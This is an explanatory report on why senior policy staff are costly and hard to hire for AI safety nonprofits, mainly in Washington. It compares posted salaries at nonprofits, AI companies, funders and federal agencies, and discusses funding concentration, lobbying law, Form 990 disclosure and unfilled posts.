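# The cost and scarcity of senior policy staff for AI safety nonprofits

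## Who hires senior policy staff, and why their cost is disputed

AI safety nonprofits are charities, think tanks and advocacy groups whose main aims include reducing severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them try to influence government policy on AI, and so look for senior policy staff, meaning people with roughly ten or more years in government, legislatures, law or national security who can lead policy work and deal directly with decision-makers. These people are expensive for a small charity, and other employers want them too. The people who run and fund these nonprofits disagree about whether to hire one senior person or spend the same money on several younger staff. Most of the argument and evidence concerns Washington, though London and Brussels have similar policy communities.

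### What the job involves

Senior policy staff do much of their work outside research itself. *Policy Director*, a job description from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonpartisan think tank, gives a fairly full list of duties. The director sets the institute's policy priorities for the next six to twelve months and, because the team is small, decides which opportunities to pass up. The director also builds relationships with congressional offices and federal agencies, represents the institute in coalitions, advises researchers on what officials need and how to frame it, gives final approval to sensitive publications and positions, and manages at least two people.

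IAPS calls this a "player–coach" role and pairs it with a "hub-and-spoke" model. Researchers lead briefings and draft quick responses on their own subjects, while the director sets the standard and keeps such requests from taking up too much of their research time. The employer is therefore paying partly to make better use of the rest of its staff.

GovAI's *Head of US Policy* describes a post that leans further towards research. GovAI, a think tank with offices in London and Washington, wants its head of US policy to begin by rewriting the research strategy, then recruit and mentor a Washington team that now has six researchers and could grow to dozens. Neither employer sets a number of years, and GovAI states that it has no specific minimum experience requirement. IAPS asks for familiarity with the federal process, including appropriations (the bills that fund the government) and requests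 for information (an agency's call for outside comment), but lists service in Congress or the executive branch only as a preferred strength. The ten-year line is therefore rough, and a strong candidate with six or seven years in a Senate office might well get either job.

### Who else hires them

General think tanks are the nonprofits' closest competitors for staff because they offer similar work. RAND, a large research institute with a long history in defence, has its own staff working on AI risk. Foundations also compete, which is awkward for nonprofits they may fund. Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), the largest donor in the field, has advertised for staff in Washington to work on US AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), who recruits grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that his teams routinely finish hiring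 rounds with fewer people than planned.

Governments train senior policy staff and also compete to hire them. Legislatures and agencies need people who understand AI, and some countries have set up specialist bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Government jobs can require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek's 2026 review of what people in the field have published about hiring. These rules shrink the pool that governments can hire from and make people who already meet them more attractive to other employers.

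AI companies hire policy staff to deal with governments and to write internal rules. GovAI's former members include senior policymakers and senior AI company staff, so a nonprofit can lose people to both government and industry. Law and lobbying firms want former officials because clients will pay for someone who knows how a committee or a regulator works and whom to call there. The movement of people between government posts and the organisations that try to influence government is usually called the revolving door.

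These employers pay in different ways, so comparing them requires three terms. Base salary is yearly cash pay before bonus, equity and benefits. Total compensation, which candidates use to compare offers, is base salary plus bonus, equity and benefits. Equity can be a large part of it at a company, but a nonprofit has no shares to give. Fully loaded cost, which a nonprofit director has to budget for, is the employer's total yearly cost for a staff member, including taxes, benefits, office space, travel and support.

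### Where the money comes from

The nonprofits depend mainly on grants, most of which come from a handful of donors. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. Next were Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, with $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, with $35 million. Coefficient Giving's share of the digest's total for the year is a little over 70 percent. That figure is rough because many entries are best guesses, some money appears under two donors, and Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants are missing, but it fits with Zurek's estimate of "likely way over 50%". Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

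Funding may become less concentrated in 2026. The digest's forecast for the year is about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which would lower Coefficient Giving's share to around 55 percent. But the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a policy group that took its money would be relying on the financial success of a company whose regulation it is supposed to discuss. Some groups will probably decline the money, or worry about how accepting it looks to the officials they brief.

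Relying on one donor is a practical problem for a nonprofit considering a senior hire. Jack Lewars (2026), an adviser to large donors, argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that a single programme officer's decision can virtually determine whether a grantee survives. He recalls strategy meetings in which staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan, and suggests that talented people prefer a field with several large funders to one with a party line. Lewars runs an advisory business and a small fund, and says readers should discount his case for that reason, but the point about survival doesn't depend on his interests. A senior salary shortens an organisation's runway (how long it can pay its staff from money in hand) more than a junior one does, and somebody leaving a secure government post will ask how long that runway is. If a field's main funder also doubts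 that experienced people are worth the price, most of the field will have trouble hiring them, whatever its directors believe.

### What the law allows

US nonprofits in this area mostly take one of two legal forms, both named after paragraphs of the federal tax code. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and private foundations can easily support it. It may not support or oppose any candidate for office, and it may lobby only within limits. By default, lobbying must not form a "substantial part" of its activities, a phrase the statute does not quantify. A charity can instead choose a clearer test under section 501(h) of the code. It may then spend up to 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its yearly charitable spending on lobbying, and lower percentages of the rest, up to a total of $1 million.

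Under that test, lobbying mainly means telling legislators or their staff what to do about a specific bill, or urging the public to tell them. A charity's policy director can explain to a Senate office how companies test their models, comment on an agency's proposed regulation, or testify at a committee's written request without using up any of the allowance. Much of the work in the IAPS job description is of this kind.

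A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare organisation" in the US tax code, can lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose and can take some part in elections, as long as electoral politics isn't its primary activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction, and private foundations face a penalty tax if they earmark grants for lobbying. Some groups therefore run both a charity and a 501(c)(4), with separate accounts, and split senior staff's time between them.

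A nonprofit's legal form affects who is worth hiring. A charity can use the skills of someone who spent fifteen years counting votes in the House only up to its lobbying limit, while a 501(c)(4) can use them every day. Money for 501(c)(4) work is harder to find, though. Lewars gives such work as an example of what the biggest grantmakers can't, won't or shouldn't fund, and Zurek writes that constraints on Coefficient Giving's positioning keep it away from whole groups of projects.

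### Three claims that run together

A nonprofit director who complains that senior policy staff are out of reach may mean that they cost too much, that too few of them exist or are willing to come, or that the money would do more good spent on junior staff. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each calls for a different remedy.

The claim that senior people cost too much is about their pay relative to a nonprofit's budget. A nonprofit could test it by making offers and recording how many candidates decline over pay. If pay were the only problem, more money would solve it, and the field as a whole doesn't seem especially short of money. Muehlhauser describes millions sitting in an account for another year because nobody has time to investigate grants. But that money doesn't help a group with ten months of funding and no promise of renewal, so a salary that is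 tiny relative to the field's funds can still be a serious financial risk for the organisation paying it.

People who call senior policy staff scarce often blur two claims: that few people have the experience, and that many have it but few want to work on AI risk at a nonprofit. GovAI's experience suggests some kind of shortage. Its fellowship programme draws nearly 20,000 applications a year, yet it calls the lack of a focused lead the largest constraint on its plans in Washington. The interview study *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* includes 18 experienced professionals who were trying hard to enter the field while some posts stayed open for months. So some experienced people are willing, and part of the shortage may come from how employers choose.

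Employers select largely for mission alignment, meaning how far a person shares the organisation's aims, in this case reducing severe AI risk. Zurek, writing about senior operations jobs, says the market mostly offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", and she thinks the same trade-off appears in most kinds of role. Her evidence is anecdotal, but if she is right, a higher salary may attract more applicants without attracting more of the ones employers want.

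The claim that the money would do more if spent on juniors is about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same money or of the same person's time. The scarcity and price of senior people aren't enough to settle it. Muehlhauser gives evidence for both sides. He names four colleagues whom Coefficient Giving hired straight from university or around graduate school, and says that within 18 months they had directed large sums and contributed to strategy. He adds that his team can take on only so many such people before it needs more experienced managers. Grantmaking isn't the same as briefing senators, but this limit probably applies to policy work too. Past some number of juniors, a nonprofit would need a senior hire to make the next junior useful, so it could no longer treat the two as alternatives.

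This dispute reflects a disagreement about what experience teaches. A grantmaker in AI governance told Zurek that hands-on advocacy is less valuable than people suppose, because feedback in policy work is weak and slow, and advocates themselves often disagree about which of their actions helped. Zurek notes that this person had moved into grantmaking early in their own career. But MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and reported that direct government experience, paired with knowledge of policy, was the key gap among candidates for governance jobs. MATS also reported that a sense of timing, relationships across party lines and a feel for how agencies work can't come from reading alone. Both views could be right, since ten years in Congress may teach someone how to get a provision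 into a bill but very little about whether it reduces the risk of a catastrophe. If so, a nonprofit that already knows what it wants from government will get more out of a senior hire than one that is still working it out.

Short timelines, meaning estimates that AI systems will soon match or surpass people at most important work, are another argument for hiring senior staff. If that happens in two or three years, the laws and agency decisions that matter most will come before a graduate who starts today is ready to lead anything, so the money should go to people who are ready now. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, an earlier study by the same interviewers, reports that several participants thought a competent senior professional could gain a working knowledge of AI safety in weeks, whereas senior judgment takes years to develop. One commenter was "pretty skeptical"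 that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring. The counterargument is that timelines are guesses, and that a field which hires only experienced people will have nobody to replace them when they leave for a ministry or a company. Junior staff may also become useful sooner than the argument assumes. Asya Bergal (2026), who funds training programmes at Coefficient Giving, says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that newcomers often do useful work in under a year. A commenter there guessed that perhaps half of the people entering the field in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at AI research, but people in the discussion that followed accepted that this worry applies much less to policy.

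### What kinds of evidence exist

The two main pay records are posted salary ranges and Form 990s. A posted range gives the lowest and highest salary in a job advertisement, so it shows what the employer hoped to pay, not what it paid. Form 990, the public annual return of a US tax-exempt organisation, names the highest-paid staff but appears long after the year it describes. Interviews can reveal why a candidate refused a job or a search failed, but the samples are small and the interviewees may have an interest in the answer. Career records show where former officials went, but not what would have changed their minds. Economists have studied pay, motivation and political connections in much larger labour markets, so applying their findings to a field this small requires extrapolation. Histories of particular organisations are vivid, but there are few of them. Cost models compare one senior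 hire with several junior ones, and their accuracy depends on the guesses used as inputs.

There is little public data on hiring for policy work. Zurek reviewed the posts and documents she could find from about three years up to April 2026, and concluded that there was "close to zero" public information on what policy and governance organisations need. The fullest account she found dates from 2023, and the newer data that point to a need for experienced political operators are unpublished. She had been around the field for only four months, and she warns that much of her material comes from a few prolific sources, chiefly MATS and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. MATS trains newcomers and Coefficient Giving pays for much of that training, so neither is a neutral source on whether the field is short of people. Most of the 23 MATS interviews were about technical research, and few were about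 governance.

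## What job postings and tax filings show about pay

Since June 2024, a District of Columbia law has required every job advertisement to state the lowest and highest projected salary. California, New York and Washington State have similar rules. Posted ranges are therefore the most current evidence of what senior policy staff cost. The laws cover only salary, so a company that also grants shares need not state their value. They also require only a range that the employer believes in good faith it would pay, so it can still offer a particular person more.

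### What employers advertised in 2026

The posts at GovAI and IAPS are the closest thing to a standard senior policy job at an AI safety nonprofit. GovAI has also advertised for a *DC Chief of Staff*, who will be the executive director's main aide in Washington, build up the office, stand in for the leadership and manage the search for the head of US policy. CivAI's *Director of Policy* is a smaller job than its title suggests. CivAI is a charity that shows officials live software demonstrations of what AI can do. The director will arrange these briefings and sometimes give them, and the posting asks for only two years' experience.

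The Federation of American Scientists' job posting *Director, AI Policy* describes a clearly senior post. It requires at least ten years' relevant experience and fluency in catastrophic AI risk, and the director would control a multi-million-dollar budget and help raise the money for it. The federation is only partly an AI safety nonprofit, since its AI work ranges from catastrophic risk to civil rights and government services.

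The AI companies advertise narrower jobs. Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead, Cyber* would be the company's main voice on cybersecurity policy to federal agencies, Congress and allied governments. Its *National Security Policy Lead* job is broader and has the same pay. OpenAI's *National Security Lead, State and Local Government, Global Affairs* (2026) would deal with homeland security advisers, police chiefs and emergency managers in states and large cities. For its *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs*, OpenAI asks for at least eight years of experience working with Republicans in the federal government, chiefly in Congress.

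Donors and general think tanks hire from the same pool. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* covers a new grantmaking team in Washington, while its *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* was a wider hiring round for its work on global catastrophic risks. OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, a technical post, and *Chief of Staff, AI Resilience* are both in San Francisco. RAND's *Research Lead* would run the institute's dealings with the White House, regulators and the intelligence agencies on AI security. The *Deputy Director & Senior Fellow* at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large bipartisan think tank on international security, would help lead its AI centre.

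Many candidates already work for the federal government, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) publishes the limits on their pay. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-ES* (2026) covers the Senior Executive Service, the mostly career managers just below presidential appointees. *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) covers the Executive Schedule, a five-level scale for appointees that starts with cabinet secretaries at Level I.

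| Employer | Role | Posted pay (US dollars) | Experience asked | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Head of US Policy | 170,000–205,000 | No minimum | Initial deadline 6 August |
| GovAI | DC Chief of Staff | 148,000–205,000 | No number of years | Deadline 16 August |
| IAPS | Policy Director | 141,000–180,000 | No number of years | Preferred by 27 February |
| CivAI | Director of Policy | 130,000–200,000 | 2+ years | Undated |
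| Federation of American Scientists | Director, AI Policy | 175,000–215,000 | 10+ years | Deadline 24 July 2026 |
| Anthropic | National Security Policy Lead, Cyber | 295,000–345,000 | 10+ years preferred | Undated |
| OpenAI | National Security Lead, State and Local Government | 201,600–325,000 plus equity | 10+ years | Posted 2 June 2026 |
| OpenAI | US Congressional Lead | 252,000–280,000 plus equity | 8+ years | Undated |
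| Coefficient Giving | Program Officer, US AI policy | 280,000, including 24,500 for retirement | Varies | Deadline 2 August 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | Senior Program Officer, catastrophic risks | 257,000–319,500, including up to 24,500 for retirement | Varies | Deadline 24 May 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Program Officer, AI Model Safety | 220,000–300,000 | 3+ years in AI safety | Deadline 30 September 2026 |
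| OpenAI Foundation | Chief of Staff, AI Resilience | 244,000–336,000 | Senior level | Deadline 30 September 2026 |
| RAND | Research Lead, AI Security Policy | 146,200–261,400 | 6+ years | Online 6 May 2026 |
| CSIS | Deputy Director, Wadhwani AI Center | 100,000–200,000 | 6–8 years | Undated |
| OPM | Senior Executive Service | 151,661–228,000 | n/a | From January 2026 |
| OPM | Executive Schedule, Levels V to I | 184,900–253,100 | n/a | From January 2026 |

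The GovAI and IAPS advertisements give a day and month but no year, though both fit 2026. The undated advertisements could be older, and CSIS's may date from 2025. Some of the pay ranges are also too wide to be very informative. RAND's covers two grades, specialist (up to $211,900) and expert (up to $261,400), and includes extra pay that staff receive when they take holiday.

### The gap between nonprofits and AI companies

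The midpoint of Anthropic's base salary range is $320,000. That is about 1.7 times GovAI's midpoint of $187,500, almost exactly double IAPS's midpoint of $160,500, and about 1.6 times the midpoint at the Federation of American Scientists. The bottom of Anthropic's range is $90,000 above the top of GovAI's standard range.

The gap between OpenAI and GovAI is smaller. The midpoint for OpenAI's state and local job is $263,300, 1.4 times GovAI's, and the bottom of that range is slightly below the top of GovAI's. Someone at the low end of OpenAI's range could match their salary at a nonprofit, but that seems unlikely for a candidate with ten years of experience in Washington. The range also covers remote staff elsewhere in the country, and OpenAI lists market location among the factors that affect base pay.

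The jobs differ, and the differences don't all point the same way. Anthropic requires candidates to hold a top secret/sensitive compartmented information (TS/SCI) clearance, the level needed for most intelligence work, or to have held one in the last two years. The government can usually reinstate a clearance that recent without a new investigation. Anthropic also prefers ten years in cybersecurity policy and direct experience at places like the National Security Council or the National Security Agency. GovAI sets no minimum experience and would consider people who might grow into the role. Part of the 1.7 therefore reflects credentials that GovAI doesn't ask for.

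The gap would probably be wider than 1.7 if both jobs were heads of policy. GovAI's head of US policy would report to the executive director and lead the whole US policy team. Anthropic's cyber lead reports to a head of national security policy, who is presumably paid more, and OpenAI calls its state and local job an "individual contributor" role, meaning the person manages nobody. GovAI is therefore offering less for its top Washington job than the companies pay for jobs at least one level lower.

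Comparing midpoints also slightly overstates the gap for very experienced candidates, who would expect the top of GovAI's range and perhaps the middle of Anthropic's. That brings the ratio down to about 1.6. A gap remains after all these adjustments, but they suggest using 1.7 as a rough central estimate of the base salary ratio, with a reasonable spread on either side.

Donors also pay more than the groups they fund. In Washington, Coefficient Giving offers a programme officer a fixed $280,000, made up of $255,500 in salary and $24,500 towards retirement. The comparable total at GovAI, which adds 10 percent to salary for retirement, is at most $225,500. The OpenAI Foundation, itself a nonprofit, starts its programme officers at $220,000 and asks for three years of experience in AI safety. That job requires deep technical knowledge, so most former Senate staff aren't candidates for it, but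 they might be for the chief of staff post.

Coefficient Giving's pay also seems to have risen quickly. Its posting for *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications — AI Governance and Policy*, which closed in January 2026, listed baselines of about $194,000 and $215,000. It described these as remote rates, with more for people in Washington or San Francisco. In May the ranges for the same two grades started at $225,000 and $257,000. If those are also remote rates, pay rose by 16 percent for the first grade and 20 percent for the second within about four months. Coefficient Giving explained in the May round that "our biggest constraint is people, not funding". A nonprofit that fixed its salary scale in 2025 may be competing with a donor that has since raised its pay.

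All of these figures are opening offers. Posted ranges don't show what the successful candidate accepted, how many people refused an offer, or what pay anyone negotiated. GovAI's advertisement, for example, would look the same whether it could fill its post at $180,000 or every finalist wanted $260,000. Posted ranges also leave out people who read the range and never applied, who may be the largest group, and senior staff hired by direct approach without an advertisement, who could well be the most expensive.

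### Equity, bonuses and benefits

Salary is the easiest part of a company's offer to compare. Both OpenAI policy jobs also come with equity, and OpenAI adds performance bonuses for eligible staff. Anthropic lists only an annual salary for its two jobs, with no figure for equity, but it offers "optional equity donation matching", which makes sense only if its staff hold equity.

Companies usually grant shares, or rights to shares, that employees come to own in stages over several years. For example, a policy lead on $320,000 might receive a grant worth $400,000 on paper, spread evenly over four years. This example is hypothetical because neither company publishes the size of its grants to policy staff. The grant would add $100,000 a year, raising yearly pay to $420,000 and the ratio of that pay to GovAI's midpoint from 1.7 to 2.2. The ratio would rise to almost 2.8 if the company's value doubled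 and fall back to 1.7 if the shares became worthless.

Shares in a private company are hard to value, even for the person receiving them. They have no daily market price, and staff can often sell them only when the company arranges a sale. New share issues dilute existing holdings, and anyone who leaves after a year typically keeps only a fraction of the grant. A family with a mortgage may sensibly value $100,000 of shares at well below $100,000 of cash. A candidate who later wants to return to government may have to sell the shares or stay out of decisions that affect the company.

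Candidates' commitment to AI safety also affects how much they value the shares. Some people who fear severe AI risk won't want a financial stake in a company that is building advanced AI. Others may see the shares as money to give away, and an employer match makes that more attractive. A policy lead who donates $100,000 of shares a year, with a match, could add more to a nonprofit's budget than they would save it by working there at a lower salary. The terms of Anthropic's match aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much it attracts candidates, but it appeals to the same people nonprofits rely on to accept lower pay.

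Nonprofit benefits are decent but don't make up the difference in pay. Besides its retirement contribution, GovAI offers $6,500 a year for childcare and another $6,500 for professional development. IAPS promises at least 30 days off a year, counting public holidays, and allows a 32-hour week for proportionally less pay. The companies have good benefits too. OpenAI gives birth parents up to 24 weeks of paid leave and matches retirement savings.

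Charities have one financial advantage that salary comparisons leave out. The federal Public Service Loan Forgiveness programme writes off the remaining student debt of people who make ten years of payments while working full-time for the government or a 501(c)(3). A lawyer with eight years at a federal agency could finish the last two at GovAI, but would generally gain no further credit at Anthropic or OpenAI, or at Coefficient Giving, whose US staff typically work for a limited liability company. Coefficient Giving warns applicants about this. For someone with $120,000 of law school debt left, the write-off could be worth more than the annual difference between GovAI's top salary and Coefficient Giving's. It is worth nothing to people who have already paid off their loans, probably including many with fifteen or twenty years' experience.

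### How government pay compares

Whether a nonprofit's offer is a raise or a cut depends on the candidate's current job. The Senior Executive Service pays between $151,661 and $228,000, but the ceiling is $209,600 in agencies whose appraisal system OPM has not certified. An official earning $228,000 would take a 10 percent cut to join GovAI at the top of its standard range and a cut of about 21 percent to join IAPS. The same official would get a raise of at least 29 percent at Anthropic.

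Below that tier, nonprofit pay compares better with federal pay. Most other white-collar federal staff are on the General Schedule, where pay cannot exceed Level IV of the Executive Schedule, now $197,200. A senior specialist at that limit would earn slightly more at the top of GovAI's range. An assistant secretary is usually at Level IV too, but Congress has for years frozen actual pay for many such political appointees below the official rate. OPM reported that the freeze ran to 30 January 2026 and that its future depended on Congress, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) on 3 February still referred to it as continuing. Some appointees may therefore earn less than their level suggests, and a nonprofit could match their pay fairly easily. Anthropic's lowest figure is more than any appointee earns and about $42,000 above the official rate for a cabinet secretary.

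The House and Senate set separate limits on staff pay. Members' pay has been $174,000 since 2009. In 2021 the Speaker of the House allowed senior House staff to earn more than members, up to Level II of the Executive Schedule. If the House still uses that level, its 2026 ceiling is $228,000. Few congressional staff come near the ceilings, and a legislative director earning $140,000 could get at least a modest raise by moving to any of the nonprofits in the table. Both chambers publish each staff member's name and pay, so a nonprofit can look up a candidate's salary before making an offer.

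The salary ranges at GovAI, IAPS and the Federation of American Scientists fall almost entirely within the government's pay scale. These nonprofits may have done this on purpose, or they may have copied one another. Either way, they can offer government staff roughly equal salaries, which makes recruiting easier unless a company also makes an offer. The benefits are less equal, because someone who leaves before qualifying for an immediate federal pension usually loses the right to keep federal health insurance in retirement. Employers and applicants report that giving up job security and career standing also affects people's decisions.

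### What a tax return can reveal

Form 990 filings show actual pay, which can be compared with posted ranges. A tax-exempt organisation must list the pay of every officer and director, of key employees earning more than $150,000, and of its five highest-paid other employees earning more than $100,000. For the better-paid people, a separate schedule breaks pay down into base salary, bonus, retirement contributions and other benefits. The form also lists the five highest-paid independent contractors who received more than $100,000, so it can include a former official who has a large consulting contract but is not on staff.

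Tax filings are slow to appear. An organisation that reports by calendar year must file by the middle of the following May and can extend that to November. Returns for 2025 are therefore still arriving in the autumn of 2026, and for many organisations the newest public return covers 2024. Anyone hired through the 2026 advertisements will have a first full calendar year of pay in 2027 at the earliest, and the returns for that year will appear in 2028. GovAI opened its Washington office in 2025, so its earlier returns can't show what it pays a senior person there.

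Some staff will never appear on a Form 990. IAPS began as a project of Rethink Priorities, a larger research charity. A project like that files no return of its own, so its policy director is listed only if they are among the best-paid people in the whole parent organisation. Most of Coefficient Giving's US staff work for a company that isn't tax-exempt and so files no Form 990. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm don't file one either. They do file quarterly federal lobbying reports, which name their lobbyists and give total spending but not individual pay.

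A board can usually find out what a rival's executive director earned a year or two ago, and sometimes what its policy director earned. The executive director's pay is a useful ceiling for the head of policy's pay, because few nonprofits will pay a head of policy more than the person they report to. It is a poor guide to the market salary of a former official, because some founders take less than they could get and a few take no salary.

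Financial disclosures by senior US government appointees give better detail than the other public records but cover fewer people. Appointees must report income from previous employers and assets such as company shares. When someone moves from an AI company or a think tank into an agency, the form can show the salary they actually negotiated. The disclosures can't give an average because they cover only people appointed to fairly high posts, but they are one of the few places where outsiders can see an AI company's pay for a named policy person.

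### London and Brussels

Pay for policy work is generally lower in London and Brussels than in Washington, though there is less public evidence on senior posts at AI safety nonprofits there. Some employers who hire across borders adjust pay by location. In 2025 IAPS offered relatively higher salaries to candidates in Washington and San Francisco than to people elsewhere. In Coefficient Giving's May round, the lowest figure for each grade was about 20 percent below the highest, "depending on team and location", and the Washington salaries it advertised that summer match the top of those ranges. British and Belgian public records are also less detailed. A British charity reports how many of its staff earn above £60,000, in bands of £10,000, without naming them, and a Belgian association's accounts give at most its total staff costs. In Brussels, officials of the EU institutions pay a tax to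 the EU on their salaries instead of national income tax. Belgian tax takes half of the top slice of a good salary, so a nonprofit whose staff are subject to it must pay a much higher gross salary to match what a Commission official takes home.

### What holds nonprofit pay down

US law limits charity pay less than people often assume. A charity may pay only "reasonable compensation", which Treasury regulations define as what similar organisations would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. Someone with substantial influence over the charity who receives more than that owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess, and 200 percent if they don't repay it in time. Board members who knowingly approve the payment can also owe a tax.

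The regulations also require the tax authority to presume that pay is reasonable if board members with no conflict of interest approve it, rely on suitable data about comparable jobs and write down their reasons at the time. The tax authority can overturn this presumption only with evidence to the contrary. Suitable data can include surveys, pay at similar organisations and written offers from rival employers. For a charity with less than $1 million a year in income, data on three comparable jobs in similar communities is enough.

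A board can compare its pay with that of companies as well as charities, because the rule allows comparable employers to be "taxable or tax-exempt". A cautious lawyer would give less weight to Anthropic's pay, since a job there differs from one at GovAI, but RAND's expert grade reaches $261,400 and Coefficient Giving pays a programme officer $255,500 before retirement contributions. With those two figures and a candidate's written offer from a company, a board could probably defend $250,000 for a head of US policy. The rule also exempts fixed pay in the first contract of somebody who had no influence over the charity before being hired, which describes most people coming straight from government. The tax is more of a concern for founders and chief executives who want a raise. Boards can still be nervous about the rule, and a small one without a lawyer may treat last year's salary survey as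 a legal limit.

Fairness between colleagues probably has more effect on pay offers. RAND says its offers depend partly on "internal equity", meaning how they compare with what existing staff earn. Coefficient Giving pays its Washington grantmakers one fixed sum for each grade, so candidates can negotiate little except the grade itself. In the summer of 2025, IAPS advertised a Senior Research Manager job with a pay range of $111,000 to $220,000 and a "salary algorithm" that set the exact figure based on location and relevant experience.

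Rules like these protect staff from favouritism, save time, and keep a charity from rewarding whoever bargains hardest. They also make it hard to hire an outsider who expects higher pay. If a senior official wants $60,000 more than the formula allows, the charity must either break the formula or raise other people's pay too, which adds to the cost of the hire. The effect also depends on what counts as relevant experience. If twelve years on a House committee that never dealt with AI count for less than four years in AI policy, the formula will undervalue the people a nonprofit wants for their knowledge of Congress. IAPS hasn't published its formula.

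Employers can sometimes get round the problem by changing the title. IAPS told candidates in 2025 that it could make a very experienced person a director of research instead of a senior research manager. The top of that range was $40,000 above the $180,000 maximum for its policy director, who sits on the leadership team. The comparison is loose because the 2025 range had to cover several levels of seniority and many countries, but it suggests that $180,000 isn't a limit for the whole organisation and that IAPS could have offered its policy director more.

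Donors' expectations are harder to measure because grant budgets and the conversations about them are private. A nonprofit normally budgets a salary months before it knows whom it will hire, and if the best candidate costs more, the difference comes out of reserves or has to wait for the next grant. Directors may also keep salaries modest because they think donors prefer it, even though no one has asked them to. Publicity makes them more cautious, since a donor or hostile journalist can find a large salary on a Form 990 in a few minutes. But Coefficient Giving, the field's main donor, pays its own mid-level Washington grantmakers more than GovAI's standard range for the person who would lead its US policy work, so it would struggle to argue that $230,000 is extravagant. A director who wants to pay that much should probably ask donors before assuming they would refuse.

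For the head of US policy, GovAI says there is "meaningful flexibility" if the salary range would stop a candidate from accepting, and it invites people to get in touch if pay might keep them from applying. For the chief of staff, whose range has the same $205,000 ceiling, it says only that there "may" be flexibility. The difference suggests that GovAI expects to exceed the range mainly for the head of US policy. It doesn't say by how much. If it paid the new head $250,000, the chief of staff would earn at least $45,000 less unless GovAI made a second exception. The flexibility is mentioned at the end of the advertisement, and a deputy assistant secretary who sees $205,000 on a job board may not read that far.

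## What employers and experienced applicants report

Advertisements and tax returns show what nonprofits offer and pay, but not why a search fails or a good candidate gives up. Interviews explain more, and in them employers and applicants describe very different job markets. GovAI receives nearly 20,000 fellowship applications a year but still says its largest constraint in Washington is the lack of a focused lead. Experienced people who want to work on AI risk describe months of applications that end without an explanation.

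Many experienced applicants conclude that they lack "context", the field's word for familiarity with its arguments, organisations and vocabulary. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, a newsletter post about building up the AI safety field, describes the pattern based on dozens of conversations at conferences. A professional takes an introductory course, decides to change career and applies for very selective jobs, and employers reject them early, even for junior posts. The writer thinks that when the person has the right skills, missing context is the least obvious reason for rejection. The account draws only on people who attended conferences, so it leaves out those who applied once and gave up.

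### Why 20,000 applications don't fill one post

Applications to GovAI's three-month training programme rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Someone who applies for both the London and the Washington fellowship presumably counts twice. GovAI welcomes experienced people from neighbouring fields, but most fellowship applicants probably couldn't lead an office's federal policy research next year. Even if applications doubled, GovAI might not gain another candidate for head of US policy.

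The vacancies are mostly for more senior people. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counts 69 roles of all kinds that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. About 46 percent had an explicitly senior title, and only 6 percent were open to people early in their careers. A single-day count exaggerates the share of hard-to-fill posts, because a job that stays open for six months is far more likely to be counted than one that closes in three weeks. The tally is therefore better evidence that senior posts are slow to fill than that these organisations mostly hire senior people.

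Policy may be short of suitable applicants at the junior end too. Weronika Zurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work. Most had plenty of applicants, but at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for. Zurek suggests they may have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements. This comes from her own survey of the programmes, which was unpublished when she wrote.

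### Which senior posts are still empty

Nonprofits rarely announce that a search has failed, so the best public evidence is how long a job advertisement stays up and whether a new name appears on the staff page. Four jobs in the previous section's pay table left such evidence in 2026.

| Post | When advertised | Latest public sign |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, Head of US Policy | New on 8 July, initial deadline 6 August | Gone from the jobs page by 19 October; nobody with the title on the staff page on 19 November |
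| GovAI, DC Chief of Staff | Deadline 16 August | Closed to applications by 19 October; nobody with the title on the staff page on 19 November |
| IAPS, Policy Director | Preferred by 27 February, open until filled | Still advertised on 10 June |
| CivAI, Director of Policy | Undated | Still advertised on 14 June |

The July date for GovAI's head of US policy comes from the *Opportunities Board*, a job site run for the effective altruism movement. The movement tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and much of the AI safety field grew out of it. Nineteen weeks later, GovAI's *Team* page still listed no one in the post. GovAI doesn't appear to have announced an appointment, though someone may have accepted the job and still be serving notice elsewhere. A search for a senior leader often takes four to six months, so this one isn't unusually slow yet.

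However, GovAI wanted such a person before it advertised the role. In its annual report, written at the start of 2026, it said it hoped to bring in people to support and lead its US work. The order of hiring is also odd, because GovAI gave the chief of staff the job of managing the search for the head of US policy but set the chief of staff's application deadline ten days after the head's. Perhaps it expected the search for the head to continue into the autumn. In October GovAI still described the chief of staff as working with the head of US policy "once that role is filled", although that wording may have been left over from August.

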